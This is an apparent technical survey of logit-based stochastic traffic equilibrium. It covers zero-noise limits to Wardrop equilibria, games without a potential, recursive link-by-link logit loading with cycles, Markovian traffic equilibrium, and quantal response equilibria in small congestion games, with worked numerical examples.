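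The selection depends on the entropy penalty. With another continuous, strictly convex penalty, the same proof shows that the limit is the Wardrop route flow with the smallest penalty. In the four-route example, any penalty that treats the routes alike selects t = 1/6, but the choice of penalty matters if we replace C and D by copies of A and B, so that C and D carry 1/3 and 2/3 of the traffic. Entropy then selects the flows (1/9, 2/9, 2/9, 4/9), while the sum of squared shares selects (1/12, 1/4, 1/4, 5/12). The link flows are the same in both cases. When link costs rise strictly with flow, the choice of penalty affects only the route flows in the limit. The logit rule's known weakness with overlapping routes therefore does not distort the link flows in the limit, although it can at positive ε.

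Li and colleagues doubt that the zero-noise limit explains why real traffic would reach the maximum-entropy flow. If ε stands for perception errors, the limit requires perfectly informed drivers, and nothing in the equilibrium model makes the errors shrink. They propose a learning model that reaches the same route flow at a fixed noise level. They add that, in practice, an analyst judging whether ε is small enough would already need to know the maximum-entropy flow, or at least a tight bound on its entropy.

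### Equilibrium without a potential

Fisk's program requires a potential, but the existence of logit equilibria and the result on their zero-noise limits do not. The previous section showed that when costs vary continuously with traffic, every zero-noise limit of logit choices is a best response to the limiting costs. A zero-noise limit of logit equilibria is therefore a best response to the costs it produces, and so is a Wardrop equilibrium.

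Uniqueness at positive ε needs more, but a potential isn't necessary for it either. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove it for what they call stable games. In terms of costs, a game is stable if, for any two traffic patterns h and k,

Σ_r (c_r(h) − c_r(k))(h_r − k_r) ≥ 0.

When traffic shifts, costs tend to rise where flow has increased. A junction where one stream must give way to another can satisfy this condition even though it has no potential function, if each stream delays itself enough relative to how much it delays the other.

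The corrected costs can be used to show that a stable game has only one equilibrium under the logit rule. If h and k are both equilibria, all routes of a pair have the same corrected cost in h, and likewise in k, so the difference in corrected cost between h and k is the same on all of those routes. The flow differences h_r − k_r sum to zero for each pair, so multiplying each route's difference in corrected cost by its flow difference and summing over all routes gives zero. The cost terms in this sum contribute at least zero because the game is stable, and the logarithmic terms contribute a positive amount unless h = k, because the logarithm is strictly increasing. Therefore h = k. A similar calculation extends the maximum-entropy result to stable games without a potential.

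### A continuum of different players

Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026), in *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, describe each player by a list of characteristics, such as an electric car's location and energy need. Each player chooses one of finitely many resources, such as charging stations. The cost has a personal part, which depends on the player's characteristics, and a congestion part, which depends on who else uses the same resource. Players can contribute unequally to congestion, for example when one car needs a longer charge than another.

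When players contribute unequally to congestion, the game generally has no potential. If each player's contribution is a single positive weight, multiplying each player's costs by that player's weight restores the potential without changing anyone's best response. There is generally no such rescaling when congestion depends on two or more separate totals, such as the number of cars at a station and the energy they draw.

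Dupont and colleagues therefore work with fixed points. Each player sees his own random cost shocks before choosing a resource. They prove that in equilibrium almost every player has a single best resource once he knows his shocks, so nobody needs to randomize. The choices look random to an observer who doesn't see the shocks. With Gumbel shocks, the choice probabilities are exactly those of a logit quantal response equilibrium, the standard model of noisy play in games with few players, extended to a continuum of players. An equilibrium exists at every positive noise level. The proof requires the Schauder–Tychonoff theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions, because a state of the game now specifies choices for a continuum of different players.

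The model also allows congestion costs to become infinite, such as when a station reaches capacity, if an empty resource always has a finite cost and some further continuity conditions hold. A resource can't have an infinite cost in a logit equilibrium, because nobody would choose it, and its cost would then be finite.

The equilibrium is unique if each resource's congestion cost never falls when its totals rise. Suppose two equilibria, I and II, had different congestion costs. Label them so that some resource has a lower cost in II than in I, and choose the resource whose cost falls the most from I to II. Everyone who chose it in I still prefers it in II, because no other resource's cost falls by more. All its totals are therefore at least as high in II, so its cost cannot be lower there, which is a contradiction.

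Dupont and colleagues recover a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium as the noise goes to zero. Under the monotonicity condition, they also prove that the players' best choices at the equilibrium costs converge to those in the unique Nash equilibrium. Both results assume that ties are rare, in the sense that for any two resources and any number β, only a negligible share of players have personal costs for the two that differ by exactly β. This assumption excludes the two-route game, in which all drivers have the same personal costs. The model also excludes routes that share links, because the congestion cost of a resource depends only on its own users.

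The two-route game fits the model if the drivers have slightly different tastes. Suppose each driver has an extra cost for route A, and these costs are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1. In the zero-noise equilibrium, drivers whose extra cost is below −0.031 take A and the rest take B. This puts 34.4% of the traffic on A, and almost every driver strictly prefers their own route. If the tastes range from −w to w, the share on A is (1 + w)/(3 + 2w), which tends to 1/3 as w goes to zero. Small differences in taste thus produce nearly the Wardrop shares without any random choice. Game theorists call this effect purification, after a 1973 result by Harsanyi.

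### Groups of drivers with different costs

Traffic models often divide drivers into a few groups that see different costs on the same links. The groups may value time differently when there are tolls, or use navigation apps that show different roads. Cianfanelli, Como and Toso (2022) note in *Stability and bifurcations in transportation networks with heterogeneous users* that such games generally have no potential. A potential does exist if the groups delay each other symmetrically, as when they differ only in their origins and destinations, or when they experience the same delays but weigh constant tolls differently.

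Cianfanelli and colleagues prove that, for any network and any set of groups, logit equilibria exist at every noise level and their limit points as the noise goes to zero are Wardrop equilibria. These limit points include every strict equilibrium, in which each group uses a single route that is strictly cheapest for it. Wardrop equilibria that are not strict may or may not be limit points.

Parallel roads are simpler because extra traffic on a road raises only that road's cost. In *On stability of users equilibria in heterogeneous routing games*, Cianfanelli and Como (2019) prove that parallel roads have exactly one logit equilibrium at each noise level, for any number of groups, and that it approaches the set of Wardrop equilibria as the noise goes to zero. The result also covers sets of parallel roads connected in series. They add that if there are several Wardrop equilibria, the limit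 is the one in which every group splits evenly among its lowest-cost routes.

The added claim is true in their own example, but not in general. The example has two roads and two groups of size 1. For the first group, the roads cost f₁ + 1 and 2f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the total flows. For the second group, they cost 2f₁ and f₂ + 1. By symmetry, each road carries a flow of 1 at every noise level ε, not just in the limit, so both roads cost 2 for both groups and each group splits evenly.

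If the drivers in the two-route game are divided into two identical groups of equal size, there are many Wardrop equilibria, because only the total share on A matters and either group can supply more of it. The groups face the same costs, so in the logit equilibrium they send the same share to A, and this share tends to 1/3 as the noise goes to zero. The proof mistakenly fixes the costs at their limiting values, where the routes tie, before letting the noise go to zero. This removes the small cost differences that support unequal shares on the two routes and gives an even split in both groups, which would put half of all traffic on A and is not a Wardrop equilibrium. The conclusion that the limit is a Wardrop equilibrium still holds, by the general argument for games without a potential.

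Groups that react differently to cost also end up with different shares. Suppose that the second group counts every cost double, so that both groups are indifferent when a third of the traffic takes A. At small ε, route A is slightly dearer than B, and the second group reacts to the difference twice as strongly. If r is the limiting odds of choosing B over A in the first group, the odds in the second group are r². The average share on A must be 1/3, so

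1/(1 + r) + 1/(1 + r²) = 2/3,

which gives r ≈ 1.597. In the limit, 38.5% of the first group and 28.2% of the second take A. Doubling a group's costs has the same effect on its choices as halving its ε, so this limit maximizes a weighted sum of the two groups' entropies, in which the second group counts half as much as the first.

On networks whose routes share links, there can be several logit equilibria, and the zero-noise limit may not select among them. Cianfanelli and colleagues study a network with four routes and three groups, of sizes 1.2, 1 and 1, in which each group has two practical routes. It has three Wardrop equilibria, two of them strict. In one strict equilibrium, every group uses only one of its routes, and in the other, every group uses only its other route. In the third, every group splits between its two routes. The logit equilibrium is unique when ε is above about 0.31.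 Below that value there are three, and each approaches a different Wardrop equilibrium as ε goes to zero.

Trips in the two strict equilibria cost between 40 and 43, so the critical noise level is less than 1% of the cost of a trip. An analyst who estimated an ε above that level would find one equilibrium and might not suspect that there are others. Following that equilibrium continuously to zero noise would not reveal them either, because by symmetry the path leads to the equilibrium in which every group splits.

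## Smoothing the choice of the next link

Both Fisk's program and the route-level logit formula need a list of routes, but a city has too many routes to enumerate. If drivers apply the logit rule at each junction to choose only the next link, each route can have exactly the same probability as under the route-level formula, and the computation grows with the number of links. Choosing link by link also allows a correction for overlapping routes. On a network with cycles, however, the calculation has no finite answer if the noise is too large.

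### Node weights

The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of a network, as Nesterov (2003) notes in *Characteristic Functions of Directed Graphs and Applications to Stochastic Equilibrium Problems*. Cominetti (2017), in *Optimization and Games in Congested Networks*, describes a model of Santiago, Chile, with 2,266 nodes, 7,636 links and 29,000 origin–destination pairs in the morning peak. If a modeller lists only some of the routes, the resulting probabilities depend on which routes are listed.

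Take a network without cycles and a single destination d, and let c_ij be the cost of the link from node i to node j. Give the destination the weight Z_d = 1 and work backwards:

Z_i = Σ_j exp(−c_ij/ε) Z_j,

where the sum runs over the links that leave i. A driver at i then takes the link to j with probability

P(j | i) = exp(−c_ij/ε) Z_j / Z_i.

The probability of a route is the product of its link probabilities. For a route from o through i and j to d, the product is

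[exp(−c_oi/ε) Z_i/Z_o] · [exp(−c_ij/ε) Z_j/Z_i] · [exp(−c_jd/ε)/Z_j] = exp(−(c_oi + c_ij + c_jd)/ε) / Z_o.

The weights of the intermediate nodes cancel when the link probabilities along a route are multiplied. Expanding the recursion for Z_o gives one term exp(−route cost/ε) for each route from o to d, so Z_o is the denominator of the route-level formula, and the two rules give the same route probabilities. A second pass then works forward from the origins, multiplying the traffic at each node by the link probabilities to get the link flows. For the earlier trip through 20 junctions, which has over a million routes, the recursion needs 20 sums of two terms.

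This way of loading traffic goes back to an algorithm that Robert Dial published in 1971. Dial kept the network free of cycles by allowing only "efficient" routes, along which the remaining travel time to the destination never increases.

### The Bellman equation with a soft minimum

Let τ_i = −ε ln Z_i, which is the soft minimum of the costs of all routes from i to d. Taking logarithms of the recursion gives

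τ_i = −ε ln Σ_j exp(−(c_ij + τ_j)/ε), with τ_d = 0.

Bellman's equation for shortest paths is τ_i = min_j (c_ij + τ_j). The smoothed recursion differs only in using the soft minimum instead of the minimum. *Markovian Traffic Equilibrium Assignment based on Network Generalized Extreme Value Model* (Oyama, Hara and Akamatsu, 2020) shows that the two operations obey the same algebraic laws when combined with addition, so the same procedure solves both equations.

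The bounds on the soft minimum imply that τ_i is at most ε ln n below the cost of the shortest route, where n is the number of routes from i. The logit recursion therefore becomes the shortest-path recursion as ε goes to zero. If one link at a junction is strictly best, it receives all the traffic in the limit. If several links tie, drivers divide among them in proportion to the number of shortest routes that continue from each link, because the logit rule gives every tied route the same share.

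### Routes that overlap

This way of breaking ties gives odd results when routes share most of their length. *Markovian traffic equilibrium* (Baillon and Cominetti, 2008) treats route choice as a sequence of link choices. Suppose there are three routes, each taking 10 minutes. One is a direct road, and the other two share a road for 9.9 minutes and separate only for the last six seconds.

Route-level logit gives each route a third of the traffic, so two thirds of the drivers take the shared road. If drivers split evenly at the first junction and again at the fork, the separate route gets 1/2 of the traffic and the two routes along the shared road get 1/4 each. The second result is more plausible, since a fork six seconds from the destination should hardly affect the choice at the origin.

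With the same ε at both junctions, the recursion gives each route a probability of one third, so choosing link by link does not by itself produce the second answer. The fork lowers the soft minimum of the remaining travel time by ε ln 2. If ε is 2 minutes, a driver at the origin therefore treats the choice between two identical final stretches as a saving of 1.39 minutes.

The remedy is to use less noise at the fork. If the noise is ε₁ at the origin and ε₂ at the fork, the share of drivers who take the shared road is

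2^r / (1 + 2^r), with r = ε₂/ε₁.

This is two thirds when r = 1 and approaches one half as r goes to zero. In one setting that Oyama and colleagues test, the variance of the errors is proportional to the shortest remaining travel time, so ε is proportional to the square root of that time. This makes r = 0.1 in the example, and the three routes get 48.3%, 25.9% and 25.9%. Different noise levels make the computation harder, because the equations for the node weights are no longer linear.

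*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) keeps the noise equal and adds a penalty proportional to the logarithm of the number of links leaving the next node. A penalty of ε ln 2 on the fork would cancel its apparent advantage and give route probabilities of exactly 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

If the costs are fixed and tied, the two answers still differ in the zero-noise limit. The share on the shared road depends only on the ratio r, so reducing both noise levels by the same factor doesn't change it.

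Congestion removes the disagreement. Suppose that the direct road costs x when a share x of the traffic uses it, the shared road costs 1 − x, and the two final stretches cost nothing. The equilibrium condition is

2x − 1 = ε₁ ln((1 − x)/x) − ε₂ ln 2.

When noise at the fork is negligible, half of the drivers take the direct road at every ε₁. When both choices have the same noise ε, the direct road's share is 38.6% at ε = 1, 47.1% at ε = 0.1 and 49.7% at ε = 0.01, and tends to one half as ε goes to zero. Near this limit, the direct road's cost is lower by about ε ln 2, which offsets the apparent saving from the fork.

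### Entropy from link flows alone

Fisk's objective contains the entropy of the route flows, which seems to bring the list of routes back. Akamatsu (1997), in *Decomposition of Path Choice Entropy in General Transport Networks*, showed that link flows are enough. For one destination, let f_ij be the flow on a link and f_i the total flow leaving node i. If drivers choose link by link, the logarithm of a route's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its link probabilities, f_ij/f_i. Adding up over all drivers gives

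H = −Σ_ij f_ij ln(f_ij/f_i).

With several destinations, we compute this sum for each destination's traffic separately and add the results.

We can check the link formula on the four-route example from the previous section. At the Wardrop equilibrium, traffic splits 1/3 to 2/3 between A and B, which contributes 0.64 to the entropy, and then evenly between C and D, which contributes 0.69. The total, 1.33, is the entropy of the maximum-entropy route flow. Route flows in which the second choice depends on the first have the same link flows but less route entropy. The link formula therefore gives the highest route entropy that each destination's link flows allow. Minimizing Fisk's objective over these link flows yields the same equilibrium as before.

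Oyama and colleagues extend the program to unequal noise by multiplying each node's entropy by its own ε. If all noise levels shrink to zero in fixed proportion, the limit is the Wardrop equilibrium with the highest weighted entropy. The weights do not affect total link flows when link costs rise strictly with flow, but they can affect how the flow on a link divides among destinations.

### Markovian traffic equilibrium

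Baillon and Cominetti built a full equilibrium model from link choices. Torrico, Boonsiriphatthanajaroen and colleagues (2024) restate its assumptions in *Equitable Congestion Pricing under the Markovian Traffic Model*. Drivers form a continuum, every node is reachable from every other, and each link's travel time is positive, continuous and strictly increasing in its flow. At each node, a driver perceives the time to the destination through each outgoing link with a random error and takes the link with the shortest perceived time. The next link depends only on the current node and the destination, so each driver's trip is a Markov chain. The errors need not be Gumbel, and the choice rule can differ between nodes, so choices can be noisy at some nodes and exact at others.

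In equilibrium, the link times lead to choices whose flows reproduce those times. Let t_a be the time on link a, and let s_a⁻¹(w) be the flow at which that link takes time w. Let g(i, d) be the demand from i to d, and τ(i, d) the expected lowest perceived time, which under the logit rule solves the soft Bellman equation. The equilibrium times minimize

Σₐ ∫₀^tₐ s_a⁻¹(w) dw − Σ g(i, d) τ(i, d).

The objective's derivative with respect to t_a is s_a⁻¹(t_a) minus the flow that drivers send onto the link at the current times. It is zero on every link exactly when the flows and times are consistent. The integrals are strictly convex because s_a⁻¹ is strictly increasing, and each τ is concave in the link times. The objective therefore has only one minimizer, and the equilibrium is unique.

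The unknowns in this program are times, so it is a dual of the program in flows. The Santiago model has 7,636 unknowns, whereas a program in flows would have a separate one for each pair of link and destination. Torrico and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to groups that weigh time against tolls differently and can switch from the road to public transport. The groups with three equilibria in the previous section differed in less restricted ways.

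Masao Fukushima had formulated the dual for Wardrop equilibrium in 1984. It has the same form, with shortest travel times in place of the expected lowest perceived times. In the two-route game from the introduction it asks us to minimize

(t_A − 1)²/2 + t_B²/4 − min(t_A, t_B)

over t_A ≥ 1 and t_B ≥ 0. The minimum is at t_A = t_B = 4/3, and its value, −5/6, is the negative of the minimum of Beckmann's potential. But the objective has a kink there. As t_A rises through 4/3, the slope jumps from −2/3 to 1/3, because route A goes from attracting all the drivers to attracting none. A Wardrop equilibrium that uses several routes always lies on such a kink, so a method that looks for a zero gradient cannot find it directly.

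With logit noise, the soft minimum replaces the minimum, and the slope becomes t_A − 1 − P(A), which varies continuously. At ε = 0.1, the slope is zero at t_A = 1.353, the equilibrium cost found earlier. The kink becomes a region of high curvature, and the curvature grows in proportion to 1/ε as the noise shrinks.

### Numerical tests

The simplest algorithm for the Markovian equilibrium is the method of successive averages. Each iteration computes the link times from the current flows, solves the soft Bellman equations, finds the flows that drivers' choices would produce at those times, and moves the current flows a fraction αₖ of the way towards them. Baillon and Cominetti proved that the method converges if the sum of the fractions αₖ is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite, as with αₖ = 1/k. The change in flows always points along the negative gradient of the dual objective,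 so the method is a form of gradient descent.

Because the stochastic dual is smooth, the algorithm can also use second derivatives, as Newton's method does. Cominetti's convergence plots cover about 250 iterations for successive averages and about 14 for a version with Newton steps. Iteration counts overstate the gain because each Newton step must also compute how the flows respond to changes in travel times.

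Oyama and colleagues found that the method of successive averages was similarly slow on a much smaller network, the Sioux Falls test case with 24 nodes, 76 links and 360,600 trips. With noise that varied between nodes, the flow on the worst link was still more than 1% from its equilibrium value after 250 iterations.

### Cycles

Real road networks have cycles, since a driver can go round a block. The nodes then have no order in which each weight depends only on weights already known. The equations for the weights still form a linear system,

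Z = WZ + b,

where W has the entry exp(−c_ij/ε) for each link and zeros elsewhere, and b is 1 at the destination and 0 at all other nodes. The destination has no outgoing links. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives

Z = b + Wb + W²b + W³b + …

The term with Wᵏ adds up exp(−cost/ε) over all walks of k links to the destination, including walks that repeat nodes. In *Cyclic flows, Markov process and stochastic traffic assignment*, Akamatsu (1996) proposed this unrestricted form of logit loading because Dial's restriction sometimes assigns no traffic to a road that carries many vehicles in reality.

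Longer walks have higher total costs, so each has less weight, but there are more of them. If every node can reach the destination, the sum is finite exactly when the spectral radius of W, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below one. Nesterov proves this condition for the sums over walks between all pairs of nodes, and shows that these sums grow without bound as the link costs approach values at which the condition fails.

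For a small example, take three junctions, each linked to the other two in both directions by roads of one minute. Each junction also has its own exit road to the destination, and the three exit roads cost the same, e. By symmetry, all three junctions have the same weight Z, with

Z = 2 exp(−1/ε) Z + exp(−e/ε), so Z = exp(−e/ε) / (1 − 2 exp(−1/ε)).

At each junction, a driver moves on to another junction with probability 2 exp(−1/ε), although leaving at once is always fastest.

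| ε (minutes) | Probability of not leaving | Average number of needless moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 74% | 2.8 |
| 1.4 | 98% | 47 |
| 1.5 | no solution | no solution |

The limit is ε = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44 minutes. Above it, the sum over walks is infinite and the formula gives an impossible negative weight. As ε approaches the limit from below, the soft minimum of the travel time goes to minus infinity, because the model counts each further loop as a new option that might seem quicker. On two junctions joined by a single two-way road, the calculation never fails while the road has a positive travel time, because the number of walks of a given length does not grow with that length.

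When every link has a positive cost, reducing the noise shrinks every entry of W, so the condition always holds for small enough ε. Nesterov proves that the soft minimum then converges to the shortest-path cost, even though infinitely many walks contribute to it. Divergence therefore doesn't prevent taking the zero-noise limit, but it can be a problem at realistic noise levels. On a large grid where each junction has one-minute roads to its four neighbours, the threshold for ε is about 1/ln 4, or 0.72 minutes. Leurent used a value six times as high for Paris, 4.3 minutes, though with a different set of routes.

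By a simpler test, due to Mai and Frejinger, the sum converges if the entries in each row of W add up to less than one, though this condition is not necessary. Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, warns that the sum can diverge even if every link has negative utility, and that the usual precaution, a large penalty on U-turns, does not guarantee convergence.

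Loops can also distort the flows when the sum is finite. In a nine-node network, Oyama and colleagues found that unrestricted logit loading put flows equal to 20% and 18% of demand on two links that lead back to a junction in the middle. Dial's algorithm put no traffic on those links, but it also left four useful links empty and sent every driver through the same final road. Noise that fell with the square root of the remaining distance cut the two backward flows to 3% or less and kept traffic on the useful links.

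Dial's restriction to efficient routes can also keep the equilibrium iterations from converging, because the set of efficient routes changes whenever the travel times do. Fixing the set at free-flow times restores convergence, but some roads then stay empty even when congestion has made them the faster choice.

*A study on logit assignment which excludes all cyclic flows* (1998) found that excluding all routes with cycles, and only those, requires listing the routes again. Oyama instead caps the number of links in a trip and computes a weight for each combination of node and number of links already used. The sum is then finite at any noise level, but short loops remain possible. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (Tran, Mai and Hoang, 2025) similarly tracks more than the driver's position, in order to exclude routes that miss a deadline or exhaust a battery.

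The random errors give every outgoing link a positive probability, so *Perturbed utility Markovian traffic equilibrium* (2026) replaces them with a more general perturbation of the driver's objective. Unlike entropy, a penalty whose slope stays finite as a probability goes to zero can leave a bad link unused even at positive noise.

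## Quantal response equilibrium with few players

When only a few drivers share the roads, each driver's choice changes the others' costs, and the others cannot be sure what that choice will be. In a logit quantal response equilibrium, each player's choice probabilities follow the logit rule, given the expected costs that the other players' probabilities produce. An equilibrium exists at every positive noise level, and its zero-noise limits are Nash equilibria. Even when link costs rise with use, it need not be unique, unlike the logit equilibrium of a nonatomic game. In a game with two drivers and two roads, the continuous path of equilibria that starts at uniform play ends at the Nash equilibrium with the highest cost.

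### Definition, existence and the Nash limit

The concept comes from McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability that player i picks option j, and Cᵢⱼ(p) the expected cost of that option when the other players draw their choices independently from their own mixed strategies. In equilibrium,

pᵢⱼ = exp(−Cᵢⱼ(p)/ε) / Σₖ exp(−Cᵢₖ(p)/ε)

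for every player and every option. Players make mistakes, but they know the probabilities with which the others choose, mistakes included.

The expected cost of a road generally differs from its cost at the expected load. Suppose a road costs k² when it has k users, and the only other driver takes it half the time. A driver who joins it faces a cost of 1 or 4 with equal probability, or 2.5 on average, whereas the cost at the average load of 1.5 users is 2.25. In a nonatomic game the load is not random, so the two costs are equal.

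Existence follows from Brouwer's theorem, as it does with many small players, because the logit responses vary continuously with the probabilities.

Suppose ε goes to zero along a sequence of equilibria that converges to a profile p*. The expected costs are polynomials in the probabilities, so they converge to the costs at p*. Since zero-noise limits of logit choices are best responses to the limiting costs, p* is a Nash equilibrium. Such a sequence always exists because the set of profiles is closed and bounded. The argument also proves Nash's existence theorem, using Brouwer's theorem instead of Kakutani's.

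As in the nonatomic case, Cᵢⱼ − Cᵢₖ = ε ln(pᵢₖ/pᵢⱼ) for any two options j and k of player i. If the two probabilities differ, this equation determines ε. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, conclude that each non-uniform profile can be an equilibrium for at most one value of ε. Uniform play is an equilibrium either for every positive ε or for none.

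### The path from uniform play

When the noise ε is infinite, the precision θ = 1/ε is zero and every player chooses uniformly at random. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that in almost every game a single path of equilibria leads from this point to a single Nash equilibrium as the noise vanishes. They proposed using the endpoint of this path, called the principal branch, to select among Nash equilibria.

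The proof relies on having one more unknown than equations, since the logit conditions provide one equation for each free probability and θ is an additional unknown. In almost every game, the equations are independent at all their solutions, so by the implicit function theorem the solutions form smooth curves that never cross or branch. Only uniform play solves the equations at θ = 0, so exactly one curve starts there. That curve can't stop at a positive θ, and it can't come back to θ = 0, where its starting point is the only solution. As long as θ is bounded, the curve also stays away from the edge of the strategy set, because the logit rule keeps every probability above some positive minimum. So θ must grow without bound along the curve. The limit points are Nash equilibria and form a connected set. Almost every game has finitely many Nash equilibria, so the curve converges to one of them.

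Other curves may exist. If one of them reaches zero noise, it does so at both ends, so it connects two Nash equilibria and turns back at some positive ε. The number of equilibria is odd at almost every noise level. Bland and Turocy note that the principal branch can also turn back over part of its length, so it may contain several equilibria for the same ε.

Zhang (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games*, extends the result to other response rules that are twice continuously differentiable, give better options higher probabilities and approach best responses as the noise vanishes. In the usual interpretation of the path, players start with no idea of the costs and estimate them more precisely as they gain experience.

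"Almost every game" means almost every game in which each player's cost for each outcome can vary separately. Congestion games with identical drivers are exceptions, and their curves can cross.

### Two drivers and two roads

Two drivers each choose road A or road B, and each driver's travel time equals the number of drivers on the chosen road. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, the drivers take different roads and each has a travel time of 1. In the third, each driver tosses a fair coin to choose a road, so they share a road half the time and their average travel time is 1.5.

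Let p and q be the probabilities that driver 1 and driver 2 take A. For driver 1, A has an expected cost of 1 + q and B an expected cost of 2 − q, so A costs 2q − 1 more. It helps to write m = 2p − 1 and n = 2q − 1, which run from −1 for a driver who always takes B to 1 for a driver who always takes A. The logit conditions become

m = −tanh(n/2ε) and n = −tanh(m/2ε),

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero.

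The even split, m = n = 0, solves these equations at every ε. To find other solutions, write f(x) = tanh(x/2ε) and substitute one equation into the other, which gives m = f(f(m)). Since f is increasing, f(m) > m would imply f(f(m)) > f(m) > m, and f(m) < m leads to the opposite contradiction. So f(m) = m, and every equilibrium satisfies

m = tanh(m/2ε) with n = −m.

For positive x, tanh(x) is less than x. If ε is 1/2 or more, the only solution is therefore m = 0. If ε is below 1/2, f rises more steeply than the diagonal at zero and then flattens, so it meets the diagonal exactly once more on each side. Two equilibria appear in which the drivers favour different roads. In the one where driver 1 favours B, the values are:

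| ε | Driver 1 takes A | Driver 2 takes A | Expected cost per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.49 | 38% | 62% | 1.47 |
| 0.4 | 14.5% | 85.5% | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 97.9% | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% | 1.00 |

Just below ε = 1/2, m grows like the square root of the distance from the threshold, so reducing the noise by only 0.01 moves the drivers 12 percentage points away from the even split.

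Three curves of equilibria meet at ε = 1/2 as the noise falls, so continuity alone does not determine how the path continues. By convention, the path stays on the curve where the drivers use the same strategy. Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, proves that the selected equilibrium of a symmetric game must be symmetric. Here the principal branch remains at the even split and ends at the mixed Nash equilibrium, where each driver's cost is 1.5 instead of 1.

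In the nonatomic case, link costs that rise with traffic make Beckmann's potential convex, and the logit equilibrium is unique. For the two drivers, Rosenthal's potential is 2 if they take different roads and 3 if they share one. Its expected value, 2.5 + mn/2, is not convex in m and n. Logit equilibria are the stationary points of the expected potential minus ε times the sum of the two drivers' entropies. At the even split, the curvature of this function in the direction in which the drivers move apart is proportional to ε − 1/2. When ε < 1/2, the even split is a saddle point, and the drivers lower the function by favouring different roads. Drivers who randomise independently cannot mix evenly between the two outcomes in which they take different roads without also colliding. A Gibbs distribution over pairs of choices can make collisions rare.

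The mixed equilibrium is also hard to learn. So and Ma give a condition for smoothed learning to settle near a mixed equilibrium. They prove that the condition fails when all players could gain by moving away from it together, ignoring the parts of their costs that they can't influence. The two drivers could gain in this way by favouring different roads.

### A small difference between the drivers

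Suppose that road A costs driver 1 an extra δ = 0.01, perhaps because he has to walk a little further from it. His condition becomes m = −tanh((n + δ)/2ε), while driver 2's stays the same. The principal branch now leads to one of the good equilibria:

| ε | Driver 1 takes A | Driver 2 takes A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.7% | 50.2% |
| 0.6 | 48.6% | 51.1% |
| 0.5 | 37.7% | 62.1% |
| 0.4 | 14.0% | 85.8% |
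| 0.25 | 2.0% | 97.9% |

Driver 1 is slightly more likely to choose B, which makes A more attractive to driver 2, and driver 2's response makes B more attractive to driver 1. This feedback dies out at high noise, but near ε = 1/2 it amplifies a cost difference of 0.01 into a gap of 24 percentage points between the drivers' probabilities of choosing B.

The path must end with driver 1 on B and driver 2 on A. If m and n were ever equal, the drivers would be responding equally to different cost gaps, n + δ and m, which is impossible. Since m is below n at high noise, it stays below n along the whole path. The Nash equilibrium with driver 1 on B has m = −1 and n = 1, so m is below n. This is not true of the equilibrium with driver 1 on A, or of the mixed equilibrium, where m = 0 and n = −δ.

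The two other Nash equilibria lie at the ends of a separate curve, which turns back at ε ≈ 0.48.

If the extra cost falls on driver 2 instead, the path ends with driver 2 on B. The selected equilibrium therefore jumps when δ passes through zero, and the expected cost per driver is 1.5 at δ = 0 but close to 1 on either side. If both drivers pay the same small toll on A, they remain interchangeable, so the path keeps their probabilities equal and still ends at a mixed equilibrium.

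*On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023) uses catastrophe theory to study how the branches at such crossings separate when costs change slightly. It also describes a "pleated loop", in which extra logit equilibria exist only at intermediate noise levels. This can happen in games with a single Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, so several logit equilibria at a positive ε do not imply several Nash equilibria.

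### A sharp threshold for uniqueness

In May 2026, Wang proved a general condition that gives the threshold of 1/2 in the two-driver game. It applies when expected costs are linear in the players' choice probabilities, plus a constant. This includes all two-player games, as well as atomic congestion games in which each link's cost is a straight-line function of its number of users.

The condition measures how strongly the players' choices affect one another's costs. Take any small shift in the probabilities, and work out how each player's costs change. From these changes subtract the player's average change, since the logit rule ignores equal changes in all costs. The projected interaction norm κ is the largest possible ratio between the Euclidean size of the remaining cost changes and the size of the shift that caused them. If

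θκ < 2, or equivalently ε > κ/2,

the game has exactly one logit equilibrium.

The proof uses the fact that a shift of size s in the probabilities changes the relevant costs by at most κs. The Euclidean Lipschitz constant of the logit rule is 1/(2ε), so these cost changes shift all players' responses together by at most κs/(2ε), however many players there are. If κ/(2ε) is below one, the response map is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a unique equilibrium. If all players keep responding at the same time, they approach it from any starting point, and each round multiplies their distance from it by at most κ/(2ε).

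In the two-driver game, if driver 2 moves probability s from B to A, driver 1's expected cost rises by s on A and falls by s on B. The same holds with the drivers' roles exchanged, so κ = 1 and the condition is ε > 1/2. The theorem does not apply at ε = 1/2, but the direct calculation shows that the equilibrium is still unique there.

Earlier work used the larger Lipschitz constant 1/ε, which gives the condition θκ < 1. For the two drivers, that condition guarantees uniqueness only when ε exceeds 1. At ε = 1, a driver who knows that the other is on A still joins him there 27% of the time. At ε = 1/2 he does so 12% of the time, so the new condition covers drivers who make this mistake much less often.

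Wang points out that "sharp" here means only that no condition using just κ and the global bound on the logit response can have a constant above 2. A particular game may still have a unique equilibrium at much lower noise. In the nonatomic two-route game from the introduction, κ is 1.5, so the condition requires ε > 0.75, although the equilibrium is unique at every positive ε.

For games with a potential, Wang gives a second condition that detects such cases. It replaces κ with λ, the largest eigenvalue of the projected interaction, which is positive when shifts reinforce themselves and negative when they correct themselves. The equilibrium is unique if θλ < 2. In the nonatomic two-route game, any shift towards a route makes that route less attractive, so λ is negative and the condition always holds.

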